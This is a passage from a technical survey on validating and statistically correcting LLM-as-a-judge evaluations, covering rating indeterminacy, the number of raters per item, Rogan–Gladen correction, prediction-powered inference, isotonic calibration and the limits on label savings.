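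The surface edits had more serious problems. Only 96 of 190 survived, including none from the two kinds that added words without adding content. At first, the model that wrote these padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence may not support. A filter removed such phrases, but the annotators still disagreed. One held that describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence claims, while the other two almost never judged that it did. Agreement on these edits stayed below the 75% that Chen and colleagues had required in advance, so they excluded both kinds.

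The S of 0.945 therefore covers only formatting, formality and clause order. It does not cover length, one of the best-known influences on judges, so a judge that rewards padding could still have received a high S.

R probably understates what the judges can notice. The annotators saw the two sentences side by side, while each judge graded them separately, which is harder. A judge might also lower its grade slightly without crossing the cut-off, which would count as no response. The 0.319 is therefore how often a small overstatement changes a verdict under this grading scheme. It does not mean that judges overlook 68% of the overclaiming in ordinary text, where overstatements are often larger.

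### Labels that surface features can predict

Chen and colleagues also examined the labels that developers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on part of each public dataset and tested them on the rest. The predictors used only surface features of the two answers, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, and had no access to the question. They correctly predicted the preferred answer in 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes.

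The abstract gives an accuracy range of 55% to 67% for five datasets, but the range covers only four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual answers, so it has no pairs to predict. Guessing would give 50%, so the predictors did 5 to 17 points better than chance.

RewardBench shows how such patterns can get into a dataset. To prevent judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, its designers required that preferred answers be no longer than rejected ones. In the released data, the preferred answer is still longer in 40.3% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer is correct in the other 59.7%, so the attempt to remove one length cue created a new one that favors shorter answers.

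These results raise the baseline that a judge has to beat. A judge that matches 65% of the MT-Bench votes does no better than a program that has no access to the question. The results do not show that the labels are wrong, since a better answer may well be longer or better organized. They also do not show that judges with high agreement rely on surface features. If a judge matches 85% of the votes, including all of the 67.4% that the surface predictor gets right, it must also match 17.6 of the remaining 32.6 percentage points, or 54% of the votes that the predictor gets wrong. A judge that relied on the same features as the predictor would match none of those. Evaluators could measure this directly by reporting a judge's agreement on the pairs where the surface predictor fails.

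Answer length alone may not explain the MT-Bench result. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation, at most about 0.01, between length differences and the verdicts of any of their 21 judges. Those judges matched most of the human votes, so either other surface features make the votes predictable or length has a real effect that the correlation doesn't capture.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

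Validation usually assumes that every item has one correct label. When raters disagree, the evaluator takes the majority and treats the minority as mistaken. In the audit of Threads posts, for example, one extra rating settled nearly all the pairs on which the first raters had disagreed, but it did not show that those pairs had only one defensible label.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which a rater could reasonably give several ratings. They distinguish two ways of asking. A forced-choice question makes the rater pick one option, and a response-set question lets the rater pick every option that seems reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, relates the two in a formula:

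O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the share of people who would consider each set of options reasonable on careful reflection. E accounts for slips of attention. F describes how people choose when they must pick one option from a set they find reasonable, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices.

Suppose 100 people rate whether the comment "Only an idiot would take that bus" is toxic, and nobody picks a label by mistake. Of these, 20 think only "toxic" is reasonable, 20 think only "not toxic" is, and 60 would accept either. When those 60 have to choose, 12 pick "toxic" and 48 pick "not toxic". The total is 32 votes for "toxic" and 68 for "not toxic", so the official label is "not toxic".

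| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings considered reasonable | 60 of 100 accept both | Both | Only "not toxic" |
| Forced choice | "Not toxic", 68 to 32 | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" |
| Agrees with the official label | | No | Yes |
| Accepts "toxic" as reasonable | 80 of 100 do | Yes | No |

Judge 1 accepts the same ratings as reasonable that most people do, but picks a different one when it has to choose. Judge 2 rejects a rating that 80% of people consider reasonable, yet only Judge 2 agrees with the official label. If a website wants to hold back comments that at least half of its readers could reasonably call toxic, it should hold this one back, which it would do if it used Judge 1 but not if it used Judge 2.

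Adding raters would not solve the problem, because it would only measure the same 68–32 split more precisely. The split would also be the same if 68 people had found only "not toxic" reasonable and 32 had found only "toxic" reasonable, in which case Judge 2 would be closer to the majority view. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to ask at least some raters for every rating they consider reasonable.

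In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges with forced-choice ratings could select one that performed as much as 30% worse than the judge their method selected. The usual difference may be much smaller. It should be largest when many items are ambiguous and the judge resolves ambiguity differently from people.

With response sets, a judge that calls every rating reasonable will always include the ones that people accept, so the evaluator should also penalize a judge for accepting ratings that people reject. For a yes-or-no question, a simpler option, suggested in the earlier version, is to add "maybe" to the choices and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable. This captures the same information as a response set.

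### How many people should rate each item?

The answer depends on what the ratings are for. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes two cases. In the first, each item has a correct label, and asking people is the best available way to find it. In the second, people's preferences are themselves the standard.

Suppose there is a correct label and each rater finds it 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%. A perfect judge would therefore agree with the majority label of five such raters only 84% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time would agree with it 77% of the time, if the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters'.

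Larger panels help only if the typical rater is right more often than wrong. On a misleading item that each rater gets right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven only 25%. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* also warns that a bigger panel is not guaranteed to be more reliable. For difficult technical answers, a few experts may be more useful than a large group of other raters.

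When the goal is an average opinion, such as how creative a drawing is, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

ρ_k = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

To reach a reliability of 0.75, an evaluator needs at least 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁ raters per item, where ρ₁ is the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. That is 3 raters when ρ₁ is 0.5, 7 when it is 0.3 and 12 when it is 0.2.

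*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, uses this rule. In a pilot with 30 drawings, the estimated correlation for creativity was about 0.32, judging by the reported reliabilities, which would require 7 raters. Because an estimate from such a small pilot is uncertain, *PainterBench* used the lower end of the plausible range and chose 12. That is a sensible precaution, but the target of 0.75 is a convention. The reliability also depends on how much the drawings differ, and the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it can't account for a bias that they all share.

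With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items. If the claim is about an average score, the variance formula for repeated judge runs also applies to human raters, with differences between raters in place of run noise. Spreading the same number of ratings over more items reduces the variance from items and leaves the variance from raters unchanged. If extra items cost nothing, the best design is therefore one rating on each of as many items as possible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings based on one rating per document were consistently more stable than rankings based on two ratings for each of half as many documents.

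*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reached a less uniform answer because it compared several measures of performance. The researchers simulated ratings based on five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness, and made one of two models worse by a known amount. They then tested thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters to find those that reliably detected the difference. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the evaluator divided them well.

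The best division between items and raters depended on the measure. For accuracy against the majority label, many items with a few raters each worked best. For total variation, which compares the whole distribution of human ratings with a model's predictions, fewer items with many more raters worked best. If people split 68–32 on the bus comment and a judge predicts 50–50, the total variation is 0.18, a difference that a majority label can't show. The advice to use at least ten raters therefore suits claims about how opinion is divided. An evaluator who only needs majority labels may do better with more items.

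Even ten ratings per item can be far too few for some measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, with the total number of ratings fixed, as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible results than a smaller number. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that simulations can underestimate the number needed when they ignore that the same person rates many items. A harsh rater who labels 50 items shifts all 50 in the same direction, so those ratings contain less information than 50 independent ones. When the simulation tracked individual raters across items, the best number per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of chatbot safety ratings. On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation assigned separate groups of raters to separate batches.

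## How is a judge's score corrected against human labels?

An evaluator often has human labels for a few hundred outputs and judge verdicts for many thousands. The outputs with both form a calibration set, which shows how the judge errs and lets the evaluator estimate how people would have labeled all the outputs. One approach measures the judge's false positive and false negative rates and reverses their effect on the score. Another starts from the average human label and uses the judge's verdicts to make that estimate more precise. Both treat the human labels as correct, so errors in the labels carry over into the corrected score.

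### Sensitivity, specificity and the raw rate

Call an output positive if it has the property that the claim counts, such as being correct. The true rate θ is the share of outputs that are positive. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of positive outputs that the judge marks positive, and specificity, q₀, is the share of negative outputs that it marks negative. Youden's J combines them:

J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

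A judge that marks outputs positive at random has a J of 0, whatever fraction it marks, and a perfect judge has a J of 1.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers are correct and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. It passes 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the incorrect ones, so the raw pass rate is 60% when the true rate is 50%. In general, the expected raw rate p is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = Jθ + (1 − q₀)

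The judge's raw rate plotted against the true rate θ is a straight line with slope J. The judge in the example has a J of 0.60, so a true gap of 10 points between two candidates appears as a gap of 6. The raw rate equals the true rate only when θ = (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 75% for this judge. The raw rate is too high when θ is below 75% and too low when θ is above it.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

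θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to LLM judges and works out how uncertain the result is.

### Three sources of error in the corrected score

The evaluator doesn't know p, q₀ or q₁ exactly and has to estimate all three. Suppose the test set has n outputs with judge verdicts only, and the calibration set has m₀ negative and m₁ positive items. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

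Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

The first term comes from the limited size of the test set, the second from uncertainty about specificity, and the third from uncertainty about sensitivity. The second term includes the factor (1 − θ)² because specificity matters more when most outputs are negative. The estimator divides by J, which multiplies every error by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². The variance is therefore almost three times the sum of the three terms when J is 0.60, and 25 times the sum when J is 0.20.

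Lee and colleagues simulated the judge from the example with 1,000 test outputs and 100 calibration items of each type. At a true rate of 50%, the three terms are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.2 points, and so a 95% interval of about ±10 points. The raw score's interval would be only ±3 points, but it would be centered near 60% and miss the true rate. In the simulation, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the raw intervals almost never did except near the true rate at which the judge's bias disappears.

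Even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would narrow the corrected interval only from ±10.3 to ±8.9 points, because the uncertainty about the judge's error rates would remain.

The evaluator could also use human labels alone. If people label 200 randomly chosen outputs, the ordinary interval for a proportion is ±6.9 points, which is narrower than the corrected interval. Lee and colleagues derive when the Rogan–Gladen correction outperforms human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854. When both are 0.90, the correction outperforms human labels for true rates between 17% and 83%. When both are 0.95, it does so for rates between 6% and 94%.

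Current judges don't always meet that standard. Lee and colleagues tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on comparisons from Chatbot Arena that involved the older model Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate. The labels may partly explain the Chatbot Arena result, because they are users' votes and no judge can predict the idiosyncratic ones.

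### Which labels to collect

The second and third terms of the variance are usually unequal, so an even split between positive and negative calibration items wastes labels. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, for example ten items of each type, to get rough values of q₀ and q₁. The evaluator then divides the remaining budget so that

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

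The rule puts more labels where the judge makes more mistakes and where the test set has more items. If the example judge passes 40% of a test set, the ratio of negative to positive labels is about 2.6, so 200 labels are split into 144 for negative items and 56 for positive ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, the interval is about 16% narrower than with an even split.

The rule uses the raw rate p in place of the true rate θ used in the exact solution, which is reasonable only if the judge is accurate. Here the true rate is about 17%, and the exact solution would give 177 negative items and 23 positive ones. That would narrow the interval by only about another 5% of its original width.

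A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows an item's true label until a person has read it. Selecting items by the judge's verdict instead would distort the error rates. If people labeled only outputs that the judge had marked positive, the judge would appear to miss no positives. The rule therefore suits evaluators who already have a pool of labeled items or can write their own positive and negative examples, though written examples may be easier to judge than real outputs.

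### Correcting the rate of a rare event

Safety evaluations often count something rare, such as harmful outputs. Here, "positive" means harmful. Suppose that 1% of a candidate's outputs are harmful and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The raw rate is 3.87%, nearly four times the true rate, and 77% of the flags are false alarms.

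The correction works perfectly if the error rates are exact:

θ̂ = (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1)/0.87 = 0.0087/0.87 = 1%

But the result is very sensitive to the specificity.

| Specificity used in the correction | Estimated harmful rate |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2.1% |
| 0.97 (true value) | 1.0% |
| 0.96 | −0.15% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the estimate by more than one point, which is as large as the quantity being measured. Lee and colleagues' code replaces negative estimates with zero. This is mathematically sensible, but a reader could mistake "0% harmful" for good news when the calibration set was too small.

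The second term of the variance shows how many harmless items people would have to label. To keep the error from specificity alone within half a point at 95% confidence,

m₀ = (1.96/0.005)² × (0.99² × 0.97 × 0.03)/0.87² ≈ 5,800

This leaves out the error from the test set and from sensitivity. Half a percentage point is also a wide margin for a rate of 1%.

Estimating the harmful rate directly from human labels takes far fewer labels than correcting the judge's score. If the rate is about 1%, people would need to label about 1,520 randomly chosen outputs to estimate it to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, since (1.96/0.005)² × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 1,520. A random sample large enough to contain 5,800 harmless outputs would narrow the margin to about a quarter of a point without using the judge at all. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore makes sense for rare events only if the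 evaluator already has a large set of labeled harmless outputs and good reason to think the judge's error rates still apply.

For evaluators who need a pass-or-fail decision instead of an estimate, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) constructs a hypothesis test. It estimates the judge's error rates from labeled data, then uses them to run the test on a large unlabeled set. The guarantee on the test's own error rate holds for finite samples.

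### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of the candidate's outputs. Say they pass 104 of 200, or 52%.
2. The judge grades the same 200 outputs and passes 124 of them, or 62%.
3. The judge grades another 1,000 outputs that nobody has labeled and passes 600, or 60%.
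4. The evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on the labeled sample, 10 points, from its rate on the unlabeled outputs. The estimate is 50%.

The last step is equivalent to adjusting the human rate of 52%. The judge passed 62% of the labeled sample but only 60% of the other outputs, which suggests that the labeled sample was slightly too favorable. PPI therefore lowers the human rate by 2 points, to 50%.

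A poor judge doesn't deserve that much influence. PPI++, a refinement, multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

θ̂ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabeled outputs − judge's rate on labeled outputs)

If λ is 0, the result is the human rate alone, and if λ is 1, it is plain PPI. With m labeled and n unlabeled outputs, human labels Y and judge verdicts Ŷ, the weight that gives the smallest variance is

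λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / [(1 + m/n) Var(Ŷ)]

If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, the covariance is zero and PPI++ gives the verdicts no weight. In the running example, λ is about 0.52, so the estimate is 52 − 0.52 × 2, or about 51%.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives a form of the variance that shows where the gain comes from. In the same notation,

Var(θ̂) = λ² Var(Ŷ)/n + Var(Y − λŶ)/m

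The first part becomes negligible when the judge has graded enough outputs. The second depends on Y − λŶ, the part of the human label that the judge's verdict doesn't predict. People therefore need to label only enough outputs to estimate that remainder, which varies less than the labels do.

### Which correction is more precise?

The table below applies each method's variance formula to the running example, with a true rate of 50%, a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70, 200 random human labels and 1,000 further judge verdicts.

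| Method | Centered on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ±10.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Plain PPI | 50% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.7 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order of the three corrections holds generally for yes-or-no verdicts. With large random samples, PPI++ has a smaller variance than plain PPI, which has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that no other regular estimator can have a smaller variance than PPI++ in that setting without further information.

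Rogan–Gladen uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores the share of randomly chosen outputs that people passed (the human rate), which is the most direct evidence about the true rate. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that PPI++ is as precise as the best weighted average of the Rogan–Gladen estimate and the human rate. In the example, the human rate would get about 69% of the weight in that average.

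The difference in interval width between Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ grows quickly as judges get worse. In simulations with 2,000 items and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. PPI++ intervals were also typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI.

Chen and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, each including Claude Opus 4, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labeled and repeated this 1,000 times. For several combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% interval around the raw judge score never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide on a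 100-point scale.

Even an interval 27 points wide is far too wide to show which model won, since the true win rates were between 45% and 52%. The comparison also omits the interval from human labels alone. Each pair had only 41 to 49 labeled votes, for which the standard 90% interval is about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing to the human labels, which is unsurprising since their J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

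PPI++ has a second difficulty when there are few labels, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from those same labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that with 15 to 50 labels the estimate of λ is noisy, and PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone. It proposes redrawing the labeled sample many times, then moving λ toward 1 if the judge is consistently informative across the redrawn samples and toward 0 if it isn't. The method also widens the interval to account for the uncertainty about λ. Evaluators with only a few dozen labels should at least report the human-only result next to the corrected one.

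### Calibration and test data that differ

Both versions of PPI require the labeled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs the claim is about. Evaluators often reuse an older calibration set instead, and its true rate may differ from the true rate of those outputs.

Suppose the running judge keeps the same error rates, but only 25% of the answers in the calibration set are correct, compared with 50% in the test set. The judge passes 45% of the calibration answers, which is 20 points too many, and 60% of the test answers, which is 10 points too many. Plain PPI subtracts 20 points from the test score and gets 40%. PPI++ does worse, at about 31%, because it gives more weight to the human rate from the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen still gets 50%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

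Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that kept the test rate at 50% and varied the calibration rate from 25% to 75%. They compared five estimators, including plain PPI but not PPI++, and only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased at every calibration rate. Chen and colleagues, who favor PPI++, leave such shifts to future work. The two recommendations therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different assumptions about the calibration set.

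Rogan–Gladen also assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the human-labeled set and the test set. This assumption can easily fail. For example, a judge that is too lenient toward long answers will have a lower specificity on a test set with more long, incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise includes the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. Estimating separate rates requires enough human labels for each group.

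If people can label a random sample of the candidate's own outputs, PPI++ is the better choice, because random sampling guarantees that its main assumption holds. If the labels come from another source, Rogan–Gladen is safer, provided the evaluator can justify assuming that the judge's error rates carry over to the candidate's outputs. Fiedler notes that one Rogan–Gladen calibration can in principle serve several candidates, while PPI++ generally needs labels for each one. Sharing a calibration has its own risks, however, when the purpose is to compare candidates.

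Most prediction-powered inference (PPI) methods for evaluating AI also assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Evaluators who use the results so far to choose what people label next, for example by sending them more of the comparisons that currently look closest, need one of the newer versions designed for adaptive sampling.

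### Graded scores and isotonic calibration

Sensitivity and specificity apply to yes-or-no verdicts. When the judge gives grades, the evaluator can instead estimate the average human score for each grade. Isotonic calibration does this, assuming only that the average human score never falls as the judge's grade rises.

The procedure starts with the average human score at each grade. Wherever a higher grade has a lower average than the grade before it, the procedure merges the two groups and gives both their combined average. It repeats this until the averages never fall. The result is the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error on the labeled items.

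Suppose people score 100 answers out of 10, and the judge has graded the same answers from 1 to 5.

| Judge's grade | Labeled answers | Average human score | Calibrated score | Share of unlabeled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 15% |
| 3 | 30 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 30% |
| 4 | 25 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30% |
| 5 | 15 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 15% |

Grades 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so they merge into a group of 50 answers with an average of 4.2. Weighting the calibrated scores by the last column gives the unlabeled answers an estimated average of 5.24. The judge's grades are also unevenly spaced, since moving from 4 to 5 corresponds to a 3-point rise in the human score and moving from 2 to 3 corresponds to no measurable rise.

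In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the judge sorted items into three grades. The true average quality of the top grade varied from 3 to 9, while the other two stayed at 1 and 2. All the corrected estimates had valid intervals, but when the grades were unevenly spaced, plain PPI had the widest intervals, and methods that fitted a straight line, including PPI++, were only slightly better. Methods that estimated each grade's value separately, or fitted a flexible curve, had the narrowest intervals.

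Chen and colleagues did not test isotonic calibration. It should be most useful when a straight line is too rigid but there are too few labels to estimate each grade separately, as is typical for a judge that scores from 0 to 100. Their general estimator also adds the average difference between human and calibrated scores on the labeled items. After isotonic calibration, that difference is zero on the items used to fit the curve, because merging groups of items and giving them their average human score preserves the total. To detect overfitting, the evaluator has to fit the curve on some labels and measure the difference on others.

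Merging can also hide a real fault in the judge. If people truly prefer answers that the judge grades 2 to answers that it grades 3, perhaps because the judge rewards padding, calibration will give both grades the same score. Calibration also can't restore differences that the judge never recorded, as when nearly every answer gets a 10.

A grade of 4 is more likely to be too high in a set where most answers are poor, so isotonic calibration has the same weakness as PPI when the calibration set has a different mix of good and poor answers from the test set. Lee and colleagues extend Rogan–Gladen to handle this by replacing the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade, then inverting the table.

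In a simulation of 1,000 conference papers with six recommendation grades, the judge avoided the extremes. It gave a "weak accept" to about 312 papers when the true number was 250. The correction brought the estimate to about 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8 papers. With six grades, the correction has to estimate 30 separate rates, and 200 labels would include only about ten items for each of the rarest grades. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or assuming that the judge is never off by more than a few grades.

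### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels any such correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the evaluator still needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as without the judge, however many verdicts the judge supplies. In the running example ρ² is 0.375, so the judge can replace at most 37.5% of the labels.

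Their main theorem is that if a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

The theorem also requires that the true labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes-or-no, that the labeled items are a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and does not use a model of which prompts are difficult. For judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for PPI++.

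Suppose a candidate answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten correct ones, so it agrees with the truth 90% of the time. This is a good judge, with a J of 0.89, yet ρ² is only 0.44. It makes as many mistakes as the candidate, and people have to find the judge's mistakes to correct for them.

The theorem covers any judge that agrees with people no more often than a judge that passes every answer. This includes the harmful-output judge, which is correct on 96.9% of outputs, because 99% of outputs are harmless and a judge that passed them all would be correct more often. The harmful-output judge's ρ² is about 0.20, so with unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ would reduce the number of human labels needed from 1,520 to about 1,200.

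High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If a candidate succeeds 94.7% of the time and a judge marks a random 5.3% of its answers as failures, the judge is unbiased and agrees with the truth 90% of the time. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers succeeded, so the evaluator needs as many labels as without the judge.

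In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that judges usually saved less than half of the labels, even when they were stronger than the candidate. With yes-or-no verdicts, the only exceptions were strong models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models used. The limit is higher for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the candidate. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from half of the labels to three quarters.

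The limit is therefore loosest when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the candidate is much weaker than the judge. It is tightest for new frontier models, which people often most want to measure.

Evaluators can sometimes get around the limit by sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Suppose the harmful-output judge has graded a very large set of outputs, and people label 200 of those it flagged and 1,000 of those it did not. The evaluator multiplies the harmful share in each labeled sample by that group's share of all outputs and adds the results. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.3 percentage points, which would take roughly 4,300 labels with simple random sampling. That interval is optimistic, because the 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain only about one harmful output on average, and the formula is unreliable with so few.

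## When does correction make a comparison worse?

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two candidates, the gap between their raw scores shrinks to J times the true gap, but the better candidate stays ahead. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) treats this relation as a reason to choose judges by Youden's J. Correcting both scores with the same error rates divides the gap by J:

corrected gap = (p_B − p_A) / J

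Here p_A and p_B are the raw scores. As long as J is positive, this correction restores the size of the gap but can't change which candidate leads. It also divides the standard error by J, so the evidence for the lead gets no stronger. The correction therefore doesn't help an evaluator who only wants to know which candidate is better.

Shared calibration uses the judge's error rates, measured on one candidate's outputs, to correct another candidate's scores. It requires fewer labels, but it assumes that the judge errs equally often on both.

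### A false lead from unequal errors

Suppose candidates A and B both answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 on A and 0.6 on B, perhaps because B's wrong answers are better written. The raw scores are 66% for A and 70% for B. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 60% for A and 66.7% for B, so B's false lead grows from 4 points to 6.7. Correcting B's score with its own error rates would have given the true 60%.

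The false lead could easily look convincing. With 5,000 outputs from each candidate and 100 calibration labels of each type, its 95% interval would run from about 3.4 to 9.9 points.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general form. Let Δq₁ and Δq₀ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on B minus those on A, and let θ_B be B's true rate. Then

raw gap = J_A × true gap + δ

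δ = θ_B Δq₁ − (1 − θ_B) Δq₀

Dividing the raw gap by J_A gives the true gap plus δ/J_A, where δ is the distortion from unequal errors. The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges this distortion. In the example, δ is 4 points and the corrected gap is off by 6.7 points, whatever A's true rate is.

Whether correction improves the comparison depends on the true gap. If B stays at 60% and A's true rate varies, correction makes the comparison worse whenever B truly leads by less than about 27 points or trails by less than about 7. Shrinkage has little effect when two candidates are close, so correction has little to fix and δ has the larger effect on the result.

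### Simulations and a test with known answers

Fiedler simulated two candidates with a true gap of 5 points and a judge whose sensitivity equaled its specificity on each candidate. The first set of simulations varied J on candidate A and kept it 0.05 higher on B. Intervals from the shared Rogan–Gladen correction contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate J, and even less often at low J. The second set fixed J at 0.3 on A and raised the difference in J between the candidates from 0 to 0.3. At a difference of 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw gap. PPI++, which used labels from each candidate, remained comparatively stable in both sets.

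These simulations are fairly mild because they set sensitivity equal to specificity, which is rarely true of real judges. When the two are equal, δ reduces to the difference in J times (θ_B − 0.5), which is zero if B is right half the time.

Fiedler then compared two candidates, the small open-weight models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true gap between them. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each candidate's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct one. A third of the questions served as the calibration set. The shared correction applied the judge's error rates on Qwen to both candidates, as a developer might if it had labels for its current model but none for a challenger.

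| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

The next table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two candidates.

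| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw lead | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

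In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the shared correction with Mistral Large put it 33 points behind. The raw scores already wrongly put Qwen ahead, and the correction made that gap 2.6 times as large by dividing it by Qwen's J of 0.382.

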